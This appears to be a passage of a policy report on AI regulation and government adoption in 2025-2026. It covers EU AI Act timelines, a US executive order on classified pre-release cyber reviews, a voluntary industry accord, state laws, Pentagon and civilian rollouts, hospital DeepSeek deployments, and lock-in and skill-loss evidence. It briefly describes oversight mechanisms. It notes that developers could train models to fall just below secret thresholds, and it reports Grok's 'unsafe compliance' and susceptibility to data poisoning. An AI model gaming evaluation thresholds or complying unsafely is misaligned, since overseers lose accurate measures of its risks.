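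A gentler transition rule covers the marking of AI-generated content. Generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks, while newer systems had to comply at once. Releasing early therefore gave companies four extra months, but every product eventually had to comply.

### Twelve months of releases

In the year between the start of duties for general-purpose models and the start of enforcement, AI companies released more than seven notable models. These included four from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was first released as a limited preview), two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and Google's Gemini 3.

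Counting releases gives the same weight to a small update as to a large advance. A better guide to how far the frontier moved is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The best score rose by 17 points in the roughly 13 months between the week the duties began and the month after enforcement began, compared with 24 points in the almost two and a half years before that.

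Legal steps are slow compared with model releases. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a product that the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. At the pace of 2025 and 2026, a developer could release one or two more models in that time.

But neither the count nor the index shows that the EU was too slow. Legal duties applied to all seven models from the day they came out, and a release during that year was not a breach. Earlier enforcement might not have stopped any of the releases, because the act does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. The figures also don't show whether any developer hurried. Companies were releasing models at a fast pace in the United States too, where no comparable federal law was on the way.

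### Executive Order 14409

The US government's main attempt to examine models before release is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In January 2025, he had revoked President Biden's AI order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

An earlier draft of the new order asked developers to submit models for review 90 days ahead, and the signed version reduced this to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign on 21 May but cancelled the event. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributed the delay to industry objections, including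 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI.

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a process with several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model".
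3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that companies running hospitals, banks or power grids, for example, can repair their systems first.

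The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, so the government may have known about the model for longer than that by the time the public can use it. But the order does not address a developer that skips the partners and releases a model to everyone at once.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still comply with the framework. If it gave all 30, evaluators would have about 21 business days, close to the 20 in the EU's Code of Practice. Take the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. On the same assumptions, including three days of setup, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 would lower evaluators' chance of seeing the failure from 99.8% to about 83%. Both figures would be lower in practice because real tests resemble one another.

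Developers take part in the review voluntarily. The order expressly does not authorize any compulsory licence or clearance, so a developer may decline the review or release a model even after an alarming result. It covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not bring a model under it.

The agencies had until 1 August to set the threshold and design the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They finalised the framework in August but still had not published it in September. Keeping the tests secret is partly justified, because publishing them would show hostile governments which abilities American agencies worry about and would let developers train models to score just below the threshold. But outsiders also cannot tell whether a newly released model was covered, and therefore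 whether its developer skipped the review.

Mingyan Liu makes two other criticisms in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner either, although partners get the most capable models before anyone else. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish criteria for partners. She accepts that another assessor would take more time and money. Publishing the criteria seems easier, since it would reveal nothing about the tests.

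### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government already had another way to access unreleased models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases that year, and published the results afterwards. The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

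| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers that sign an agreement | Developers that volunteer |
| Which models | Major new models | Models above a classified cyber threshold |
| When | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Lead role | CAISI | The NSA director decides which models are covered |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

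The order moves the main decision from NIST, a civilian body that had published evaluations, to the NSA, an intelligence agency with a secret standard. NIST is now only one of several agencies to consult. The NSA has hacking expertise that NIST can't match, and a serious cyber test probably has to use classified knowledge, but the public learns less under this arrangement.

### The White House Accord

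On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to study the auditor's reports, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The text allows for turning these steps into law later, but the same day opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made reviews mandatory.

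AP reported that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including to improve safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

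The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will introduce controls, including controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
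- By 31 January 2027 each company should have minimum standards for its internal controls in place. It will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can at least ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so an auditor hired on time may at first have no agreed standard to audit against. Hiring early can still make sense if the auditor helps design the controls.

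None of the accord's milestones depends on a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, seven weeks after signing the accord, which did not yet require anyone to have an auditor. A company that launched a model on 30 January 2027 could also be complying with the accord. However, cooperation in the race models requires information about rivals, and an auditor could supply some of it if the companies let the auditor publish enough.

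### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, served as a model for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

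New York therefore left about a year between signing its law and the start of developers' duties, four times as long as California did. Models released in 2026 came out before those duties began, but this mattered less because California already required large developers selling in both states to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. When state laws have similar requirements, the earliest one determines when developers must start most of the practical work.

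Federal policy makes these dates less certain. On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered excessive. According to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also directed the Department of Commerce to identify "onerous" laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can lead a company to delay spending on compliance or a legislature to settle for a weaker bill.

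### Should legislators wait?

The European Union said in the Omnibus that it was delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national oversight authorities were not ready. The standards show a company how it can meet a duty, for example by specifying how to test a system's accuracy. Without them, each company would have had to guess what compliance meant, and might have had to redo the work once they appeared. Legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs too much.

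This is a good reason to postpone the duties, but not to exempt products first sold during the delay. Legislators could have moved the duties for hiring tools to December 2027 and kept August 2026 as the last date for an exempt sale. A company that launched a tool in March 2027 would then have had nine months to make it comply. Even if the company had designed the tool without knowing the standards, it would have known that they were coming, so it would have been in a much better position than a company that launched in 2023.

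The delay also does not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to ensure they are, but the original timetable also depended on standards arriving in time. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare, and their lack of preparation can then be used to justify further delay.

The second argument for waiting is the cost of compliance. It is strongest for small companies, and the Omnibus gives them and somewhat larger firms several kinds of relief. For a developer that raises tens of billions of dollars, the cost of documenting a model is trivial, and the real burden is delay, which was also Trump's worry about China. But if ChinaTalk is right that American delays hold up Chinese labs too, a 90-day review would shorten the US lead by much less than three months.

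The third argument is that an early law may regulate the wrong thing, as the history of the AI Act shows. When the Commission proposed the act in April 2021, attention was on particular uses of AI, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. If they had finished in a year, the act would have largely missed the models that now cause the most concern. Even the final version may cover the wrong stage, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and the Commission accepts that the act does not normally apply then.

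Legislators can leave parts of a law open to change. The European Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models without a new act, and California reviews its definition of a frontier model every year. This flexibility helps when thresholds go out of date, but a threshold that is easy to raise is also easier for companies to lobby against. Flexible thresholds also would not have helped with the AI Act's focus on products already on the market.

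Another reply, from Ziosi and colleagues, is to begin with rules that produce evidence. SB 53 lets companies choose their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, while public bodies check the claims. A legislature can require disclosure before it knows which precautions work, then use what it learns to write a stricter law. But disclosure alone would not stop a developer from reporting a serious risk and releasing the model anyway.

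Legislators can also act quickly when a harm is easy to define. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. In July legislators adopted the Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties but also introduced a new prohibition. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. In this case, though, the harm had already happened before legislators acted.

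## Governments that adopt before they evaluate

Governments buy frontier models as well as regulate them. A ministry can refuse to pay for an untested model without a new law or anyone else's agreement. In 2025 and 2026, however, public bodies in the United States and China often deployed general-purpose models first and left much of the evaluation for later.

### How a public purchase normally works

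Suppose a benefits office wants help drafting letters. It first defines what it needs, including which letters the tool would draft and how many errors the office could accept. Security staff then decide whether the product will protect the data employees put into it, a decision American agencies call an authorization to operate. Next, the office tests the product on its own work, such as old cases where it knows the right answer. It then signs a contract that sets the price, the rights to the data and the terms for leaving. After some months, it reviews the results and decides whether to renew.

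A fast track usually shortens the security step but keeps it, because leaked government data is an obvious and embarrassing failure. Testing and review are easier to postpone, because a general-purpose assistant has no single job to test it on and staff appear able to judge its answers. An agency may even skip defining its need if it buys the tool for everyone and asks them to find uses for it.

A security authorization cannot stand in for the missing test. A model can keep every document confidential and still misstate what the documents say.

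### Thirty days from public release

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department (renamed the Department of War by the Trump administration), signed a memorandum on AI strategy. It directs the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree a delivery schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed" within 30 days of their release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models (Department of War, 2026).

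The memorandum requires the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days, but does not order it to deploy every model that fast. Thirty days also roughly matches the EU's yardstick for outside testing, so the deadline alone does not rule out a serious test. But the department has to fit integration and security approval into the same month, and the memorandum reserves none of that time for testing. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and security authorizations. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute.

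The memorandum states explicitly that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That may be true in some cases, but the memorandum gives no estimate of either risk. The department would need the tests it wants to bypass to move faster in order to estimate them.

The memorandum offers some protection against a bad choice. It directs programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts, so that the department could replace a failing model without the main contractor's help. It also orders benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, though these concern ideological slant more than reliability in military work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on another provision, that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model.

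Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available to defense staff eight weeks after commercial customers got it, following several weeks in preview, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). That is nearly twice the target, but still far quicker than the 18 months Microsoft took to put GPT-4 into its top-secret government cloud, a contrast drawn in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the top-secret cloud has no connection to the internet and Gemini went to an unclassified system.

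### GenAI.mil

That system is GenAI.mil, the department's general AI assistant. It launched on 9 December 2025, exactly a month before Hegseth signed the memorandum, with an email inviting staff to try a version of Gemini. Many employees were so surprised that they suspected a hoax, a virus or a cybersecurity test, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an official account by Lopez, reports that Hegseth told all staff to start using the platform at once and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

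Google told Nextgov that GenAI.mil had a million users within a month. By the end of August 2026 it had 1.7 million, in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune (2026)), so more than half of the growth came before the strategy existed. User counts are a poor guide to reliance, since they may include people who logged in once. A Pentagon official confirmed to DefenseScoop that five of the six military branches had adopted GenAI.mil over their older systems within about two months, which is a better sign of commitment.

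Before launch, the department cleared the platform for Impact Level 5, a security category that includes sensitive unclassified information, but it relied on users to check the accuracy of outputs. Hegseth directed them to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. This is sensible advice, but checking takes up some of the time the tool saves, and a busy employee can easily skip it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later recalled that the rules for using AI had been unclear, "so we just blew through that" (quoted in The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

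By April, users of the platform had built more than 100,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The tool for building them requires hardly any training to use. Nextgov reports that these agents may handle the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Even a thorough test of Gemini as a chat assistant would reveal little about how an agent built by a supply clerk behaves when it takes a dozen steps by itself.

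Other models took longer. The department announced Grok for the platform in December 2025 and was preparing ChatGPT by February, but it did not launch either there until 31 August 2026. Even when the memorandum puts officials under pressure to move quickly, they still have to do the technical and contractual work.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

Low prices pushed civilian agencies to adopt AI. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that any agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA (2025)). A GSA spokesperson said the earlier price was $191 per user per year, or $191,000 for an agency with 1,000 users (Washington Examiner, *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). Anthropic also offered its models for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents.

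FedRAMP, the government's main security review for cloud products, began examining ChatGPT only after the offer. In FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use*, several people said the low prices seemed designed to make agencies hurry their own approvals, which they can issue without waiting for FedRAMP. FedRAMP authorized ChatGPT on 27 April 2026, more than eight months after the offer was made and five months before the offer ended. OpenAI (2026) credits the authorization to a new FedRAMP process that relies more on automated checks, and maintains that the process did not sacrifice rigour for speed.

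FedRAMP examines security, and no general rule required an agency to test ChatGPT's accuracy before staff used it. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office calls for testing before "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive this. Drafting an email needs no such test. This is a weakness because an employee can move from emails to benefit decisions with the same assistant, without a new purchase that would prompt anyone to ask for a test.

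The $1 agreement expired on 30 September 2026. A 27-month agreement replaced it the next day, and agencies now pay for what they use at half the normal rate. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI also dropped its usual fee of $15 per user per month. Heavier use cost an agency nothing extra under the old terms but now raises its bill, so the agencies that adopted ChatGPT most widely face the largest increase. The terms are still mild, because agencies have no minimum spend, can stop at any time and keep the discount until the end of 2028.

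GSA says the first round of offers lets agencies try new technology before making a long commitment. That is a good reason for a low price if somebody evaluates the trial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that GSA and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs were not ready to share lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require them to collect any. Officials had told GAO that early testing, continuous evaluation and pricing were among the hard parts of buying AI.

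GSA publishes one result, a saving of about $1.4 billion from its AI agreements, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees they cover. The figure presumably measures discounts. It does not show that agencies would have bought the products at full price, or that any employee works better with them.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

China has set its AI goals in terms of adoption. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, across fields from industry to public services. Chinese health policy aims for every primary care provider to use AI diagnostic tools by 2030, The Wire China reports. An official can meet such a target by installing tools that don't work well.

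Chinese hospitals had started before the plan appeared. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model that anyone could download and use for free. The first of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals to install it did so on 10 February, less than four weeks after the release date given in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and within the 30 days that the Pentagon later adopted as its aim. At least 300 Chinese hospitals were using DeepSeek's models by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025), and The Wire China cites a count of 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

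A hospital that downloads a free AI model skips much of the purchasing process. It does not have to justify a large budget or negotiate with the developer, and somebody might have asked for test results at either step.

In April 2025 a team that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, published a warning about DeepSeek's models in the medical journal JAMA. The models tended to produce plausible but false statements, the team wrote, and doctors might come to trust them too much. More cautious doctors would have to check the output when time was short. Hospitals that ran the model on their own computers to keep patient records private also had to secure it, and many lacked the means to do so. The paper did not measure harm to patients.

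Jiang and colleagues later looked for the missing evidence. They searched the websites and social media accounts of the top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 of them. Hospitals intended 60% of these to help with diagnosis and 40% to recommend treatment or medication. For 21 of the 58, the hospital mentioned an assessment before deployment. It gave results for 13 and identified risks for five. No hospital explained how it had done its tests. The accuracy that hospitals claimed was generally higher than what researchers found:

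| Task | Hospitals' own figures | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62–89% against known answers, 76–93% when experts judged |
| Treatment and medication | 85–95% | 64–87% |

The gap does not prove that hospitals exaggerated, since they may have tested the model on easier cases or adapted it to their own work. The studies are also limited. Half used 21 cases or fewer, most of the cases were simulated, and none examined a system that a hospital had installed. The first study came out on 28 February, after hospitals had begun installing the model. In early 2025, then, there was hardly any public evidence on whether these systems were safe for patients.

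Hospitals may have run tests that they never published, and a hospital that installs a model may not use it. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, argues that adoption of DeepSeek has been much more limited than the headlines suggest, with weak sales of machines that run the full-sized model. Some leading hospitals, including Peking Union Medical College Hospital, do run that version, according to *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*.

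The rush also had causes other than orders to hospitals. Jiang and colleagues point to competition between hospitals that did not want to seem backward, and to national rules that bind the developers of AI services but place few duties on the hospitals that use them.

### ChatGPT in Estonian schools

Estonia introduced national access more gradually. In February 2025 its government and OpenAI announced that secondary schools would get ChatGPT Edu, a version for educational institutions. The programme, AI Leap, was due to begin that September with about 20,000 pupils in two year groups and to add vocational schools a year later. It included teacher training, and the state shared the cost with private companies.

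Starting with two year groups limits the damage if the tool harms learning, but this first stage can work as a test only if the decision to expand depends on its results. The announcement included no results from a trial in Estonian schools and did not specify any outcome that would lead schools to stop. The plan to expand was also in place before the first pupils had logged in.

### Testing the case for speed

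The Pentagon's memorandum rests mainly on the argument that a careful, slow military could lose to an adversary that adopts AI faster. This is a serious argument for systems that affect combat, but GenAI.mil mostly helps with office work, and getting a better drafting assistant two months later would hardly alter the balance with China. Haste can also help the adversary. *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that people who reviewed Grok for the government found it more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. Officials also found Grok good at playing the enemy in war games. These findings came from examining the model, and they help a commander decide where to use it.

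Better service is the argument that appeals most to civilian agencies and hospitals. Several examples come from the Pentagon. A laboratory director cut the time needed to draft work orders from weeks to hours, and Navy Recruiting Command expects a new database to save ten weeks of labour a year. Michael also credits AI with greatly speeding up the reports that the department must send to Congress, which numbered about 1,400 in 2020 (Fortune (2026)). In China, a hospital in Xuzhou claimed that robots calling patients did seven hours of follow-up work in ten minutes. That is a 42-fold gain, so it may be the same case as the 40-fold gain reported in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025).

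The institutions chose these examples themselves, and none includes a measure of quality. Producing a report to Congress in a tenth of the time is no improvement if the report misinforms the people who oversee the department. Faster follow-up also does not show that a model can diagnose.

Two British evaluations of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were published in 2025. In the larger one, 20,000 civil servants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. In the smaller one, the Department for Business and Trade found that staff liked the tool and did some tasks faster, but found no solid evidence that the department had become more productive. These results are compatible, since people can overestimate the time they save or spend it on work that adds little. Both trials used the tools of late 2024, so current models may well do better. The trials still show that an agency can evaluate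 an assistant in about three months, and that asking users is not enough to establish whether it raises productivity.

Independent results from GenAI.mil may take some time. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced a new review of the department's response to earlier AI recommendations on 29 June, more than six months after GenAI.mil launched.

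Another argument for moving fast is that staff will use AI whatever their employer decides. If they paste official documents into personal accounts, a secure government version reduces the risk from the first day. This seems to be the best argument for speed. It supports a quick security authorization and a modest range of uses, but not 100,000 agents or treatment recommendations, which employees could not easily have set up themselves.

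### Customer, promoter and evaluator

In the United States, the same officials often buy a model, promote its use and judge whether it is good enough. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates the discounts and publicises the savings. It also has a team that attacks models to find their faults, and it has a safety board that approves models by "family", as its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech*. GSA said in a statement to FedScoop that its pace balances "uncompromising evaluation standards" with the need to "revolutionize" the federal workforce's technology.

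Having the same government body buy and test a model has some advantages. A customer suffers when a product fails, so it has a reason to test honestly, and a large order gives it the bargaining power to demand access to the model. Few people in government know how to test a frontier model, and having them work closely with the buyers lets them ask about the work the model will be used for.

Grok shows how adopting AI before evaluating it can go wrong. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal, relying largely on unnamed sources, reported that a GSA team had sent senior officials a report describing Grok's safety failures as part of "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance". Josh Gruenbaum, who ran federal purchasing at GSA, responded that the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its schedule of approved products. Wired reported that the White House had earlier told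 GSA to restore Grok to its offerings after the agency removed it. At the Pentagon, the head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, resigned partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government standards.

The Pentagon's spokesman responded by calling xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies. A government can reasonably want its domestic firms to succeed, but officials who call a supplier a national champion will find it awkward to publish a finding against its product. When Grok reached GenAI.mil six months later, Lopez's official account listed its features and the free training but gave no test results.

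The warnings had some effect. Grok stayed off USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models, largely because of safety concerns. A classified review by the National Security Agency in November 2024 had already discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using it. But the evaluators had no power to delay a purchase or to tell the public what they had found.

Under federal guidance, agencies should reassess an AI system they have already adopted if it presents a serious risk, rather than rely on an earlier approval, as Lawfare points out. A post at the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that this guidance rules out continued use of Grok because it produced sexual images of real people without their consent. However, the agencies that would have to reach that conclusion are the ones that approved Grok.

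The Pentagon has an evaluator independent of the officials who buy equipment. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, and its director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the military's use of commercial AI, saw the cut as a sign that the department wanted faster adoption without the checks it had used since the 1980s.

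## How use turns into dependence before institutions measure it

A test before purchase measures how well a model does a job, but it cannot measure how hard it would be to stop using the model two years later, because that depends on what the buyer's staff do in the meantime.

Suppose an insurer's claims office uses a program for handling documents, and the supplier adds an AI assistant that is turned on by default. A few claims handlers try it on long files, find the summaries useful and keep using it. After some months the manager notices that everyone closes more files a day, so she raises the daily target and doesn't replace two people who leave. Nobody updates the checklist that handlers used to follow when they read files themselves, and new recruits never learn it. If the office has to give up the assistant, it will have to update the checklist, train the recruits to use it and replace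 the two people who left.

The switching cost, in money, time and lost performance, was close to zero on the day the assistant appeared, since a handler could ignore the button. It rose a little as handlers got used to the assistant, and much more when the manager based the new target on the tool and handlers began to lose the old skill. Nobody decided to become dependent. The closest anyone came was setting the new target, which the manager would probably describe as a staffing matter. An insurer that examines AI only when it signs a contract would miss this, because the assistant was added to a program the insurer had already bought.

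### Copilot in Microsoft 365

In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot, an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. Subscribers in Australia and a few Asian countries had received it some months earlier. Copilot appeared in subscribers' programs by default, and anyone who didn't want it had to find the setting that turned it off. Microsoft also raised the price by $3 a month in the United States. In Australia, the Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year.

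Subscribers could keep the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had told about 2.7 million customers they could pay more or cancel, without mentioning the Classic plan. The regulator said customers found out about that plan only if they began to cancel. Microsoft apologised the following month and offered refunds to people who switched to the Classic plan.

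The case is good evidence of how an assistant can reach millions of people who never chose it, but it does not show that they came to rely on it. The plans included only a limited monthly allowance of AI use. Large employers have more protection than households because an administrator can usually switch a feature off for everyone. But the administrator first has to notice the feature and have a reason to object, and a summary button in a word processor rarely seems to need a risk assessment.

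### Arthur's model of lock-in

The claims office became dependent through its own habits. Other people's choices can also tie a buyer to a product, as the economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model's simplest form, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order and each choose once. Half would prefer A if nobody else had chosen yet, and half would prefer B. Each technology is worth the customer's own valuation of it plus an amount r for every earlier adopter of it, so it becomes more attractive as more people use it.

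Take a customer who prefers B by a gap g. If A is ahead by L adopters, its lead adds r × L to its advantage, and the customer abandons B once

r × L > g, or L > g/r.

With a gap of 10 and an r of 0.5, the threshold is 10/0.5 = 20. When A leads by exactly 20, the two options are equally good for this customer. Once the lead exceeds 20, everybody chooses A, including the people who like B better, and the lead can only grow.

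Before that point, the lead rises and falls at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. With these numbers, it takes an average of 441 customers (21 × 21) for one side to get 21 ahead. If neither side has a head start, each wins half the time. If A signs up ten customers before B is on sale, A's chance of taking the whole market rises to 31 in 42, or 74%. Ten early customers can matter a great deal in a market that later has millions, which gives a company another reason to release first.

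Undoing the result becomes steadily harder. Once A leads by 100, a customer who prefers B needs an extra benefit of more than 40 to choose it (0.5 × 100 − 10), four times the original gap. At a lead of 1,000, the figure is 490. This is why Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge a locked-in technology. He added that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it sooner. The winner may also be the worse technology. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he stressed that small early accidents do not always average out, so even full knowledge of supply and demand may not be enough to predict which technology wins.

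The benefit r can come from several sources. In an example from *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same gauge. Users of an AI service similarly gain when colleagues share instructions that work well and new employees already know the tool. Suppliers also gain from having more users. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a loop in which more users generate more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. The board, which coordinates national financial authorities, also notes that AI agents could increase reliance on the firms that build them, because agents are designed to connect to more of a company's other tools. Several large suppliers sell the computing, the model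 and the application together, which makes it harder to replace just one.

Other features of the market make r smaller. Many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. If shared formats cut r from 0.5 to 0.05, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 200, and lock-in takes about 40,000 customers on average instead of 441. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, let a company run AI on its own machines, though the board noted in 2025 that closed models were generally stronger and more widely used. The best model also changes every few months, which gives customers a reason to stay ready to switch.

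Arthur's model therefore fits a whole workplace suite better than it fits a bare AI model that programmers reach over the internet. His customers choose once and never leave, so the model explains what newcomers pick but does not explain what earlier adopters, such as the claims office, would pay to get out. A shared format could let the office change AI suppliers in an afternoon, but it would not make it easy to go back to working without AI, because there might still be nobody who can read a file unaided.

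### What happens to the old skill

The most discussed evidence that people lose a skill after AI is introduced comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

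At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths, and from then on they used it in randomly chosen examinations. The researchers retrospectively compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5). According to The Hospitalist, the researchers had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected, but the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates.

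If lost skill caused the fall, it happened remarkably fast, but the study cannot establish the cause. Patients were randomly assigned to AI or no AI only after the tool arrived, so patients and working conditions may have differed in the earlier months. With AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have got worse and the tool made up only part of the loss, or something else, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, may have lowered detection in both groups. The larger fall at the best centres is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an unusually high rate in one period tends to be followed by a lower one in the next. The researchers emphasised the limits of an observational study and asked for more research, according to the media release on Scimex.

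The tool was also a specialised image detector, not a frontier model. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a later experiment by Shen and Tamkin, tested an assistant closer to those that offices use and assigned participants at random. The 52 participants, mostly junior software developers, worked on tasks with a programming library they did not know, and half of the participants had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

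This small study covered a single session and measured how people acquire a skill rather than how they lose one they have. An institution can lose a skill either way, since its experienced staff eventually retire and leave the work to recruits who may never have learned it.

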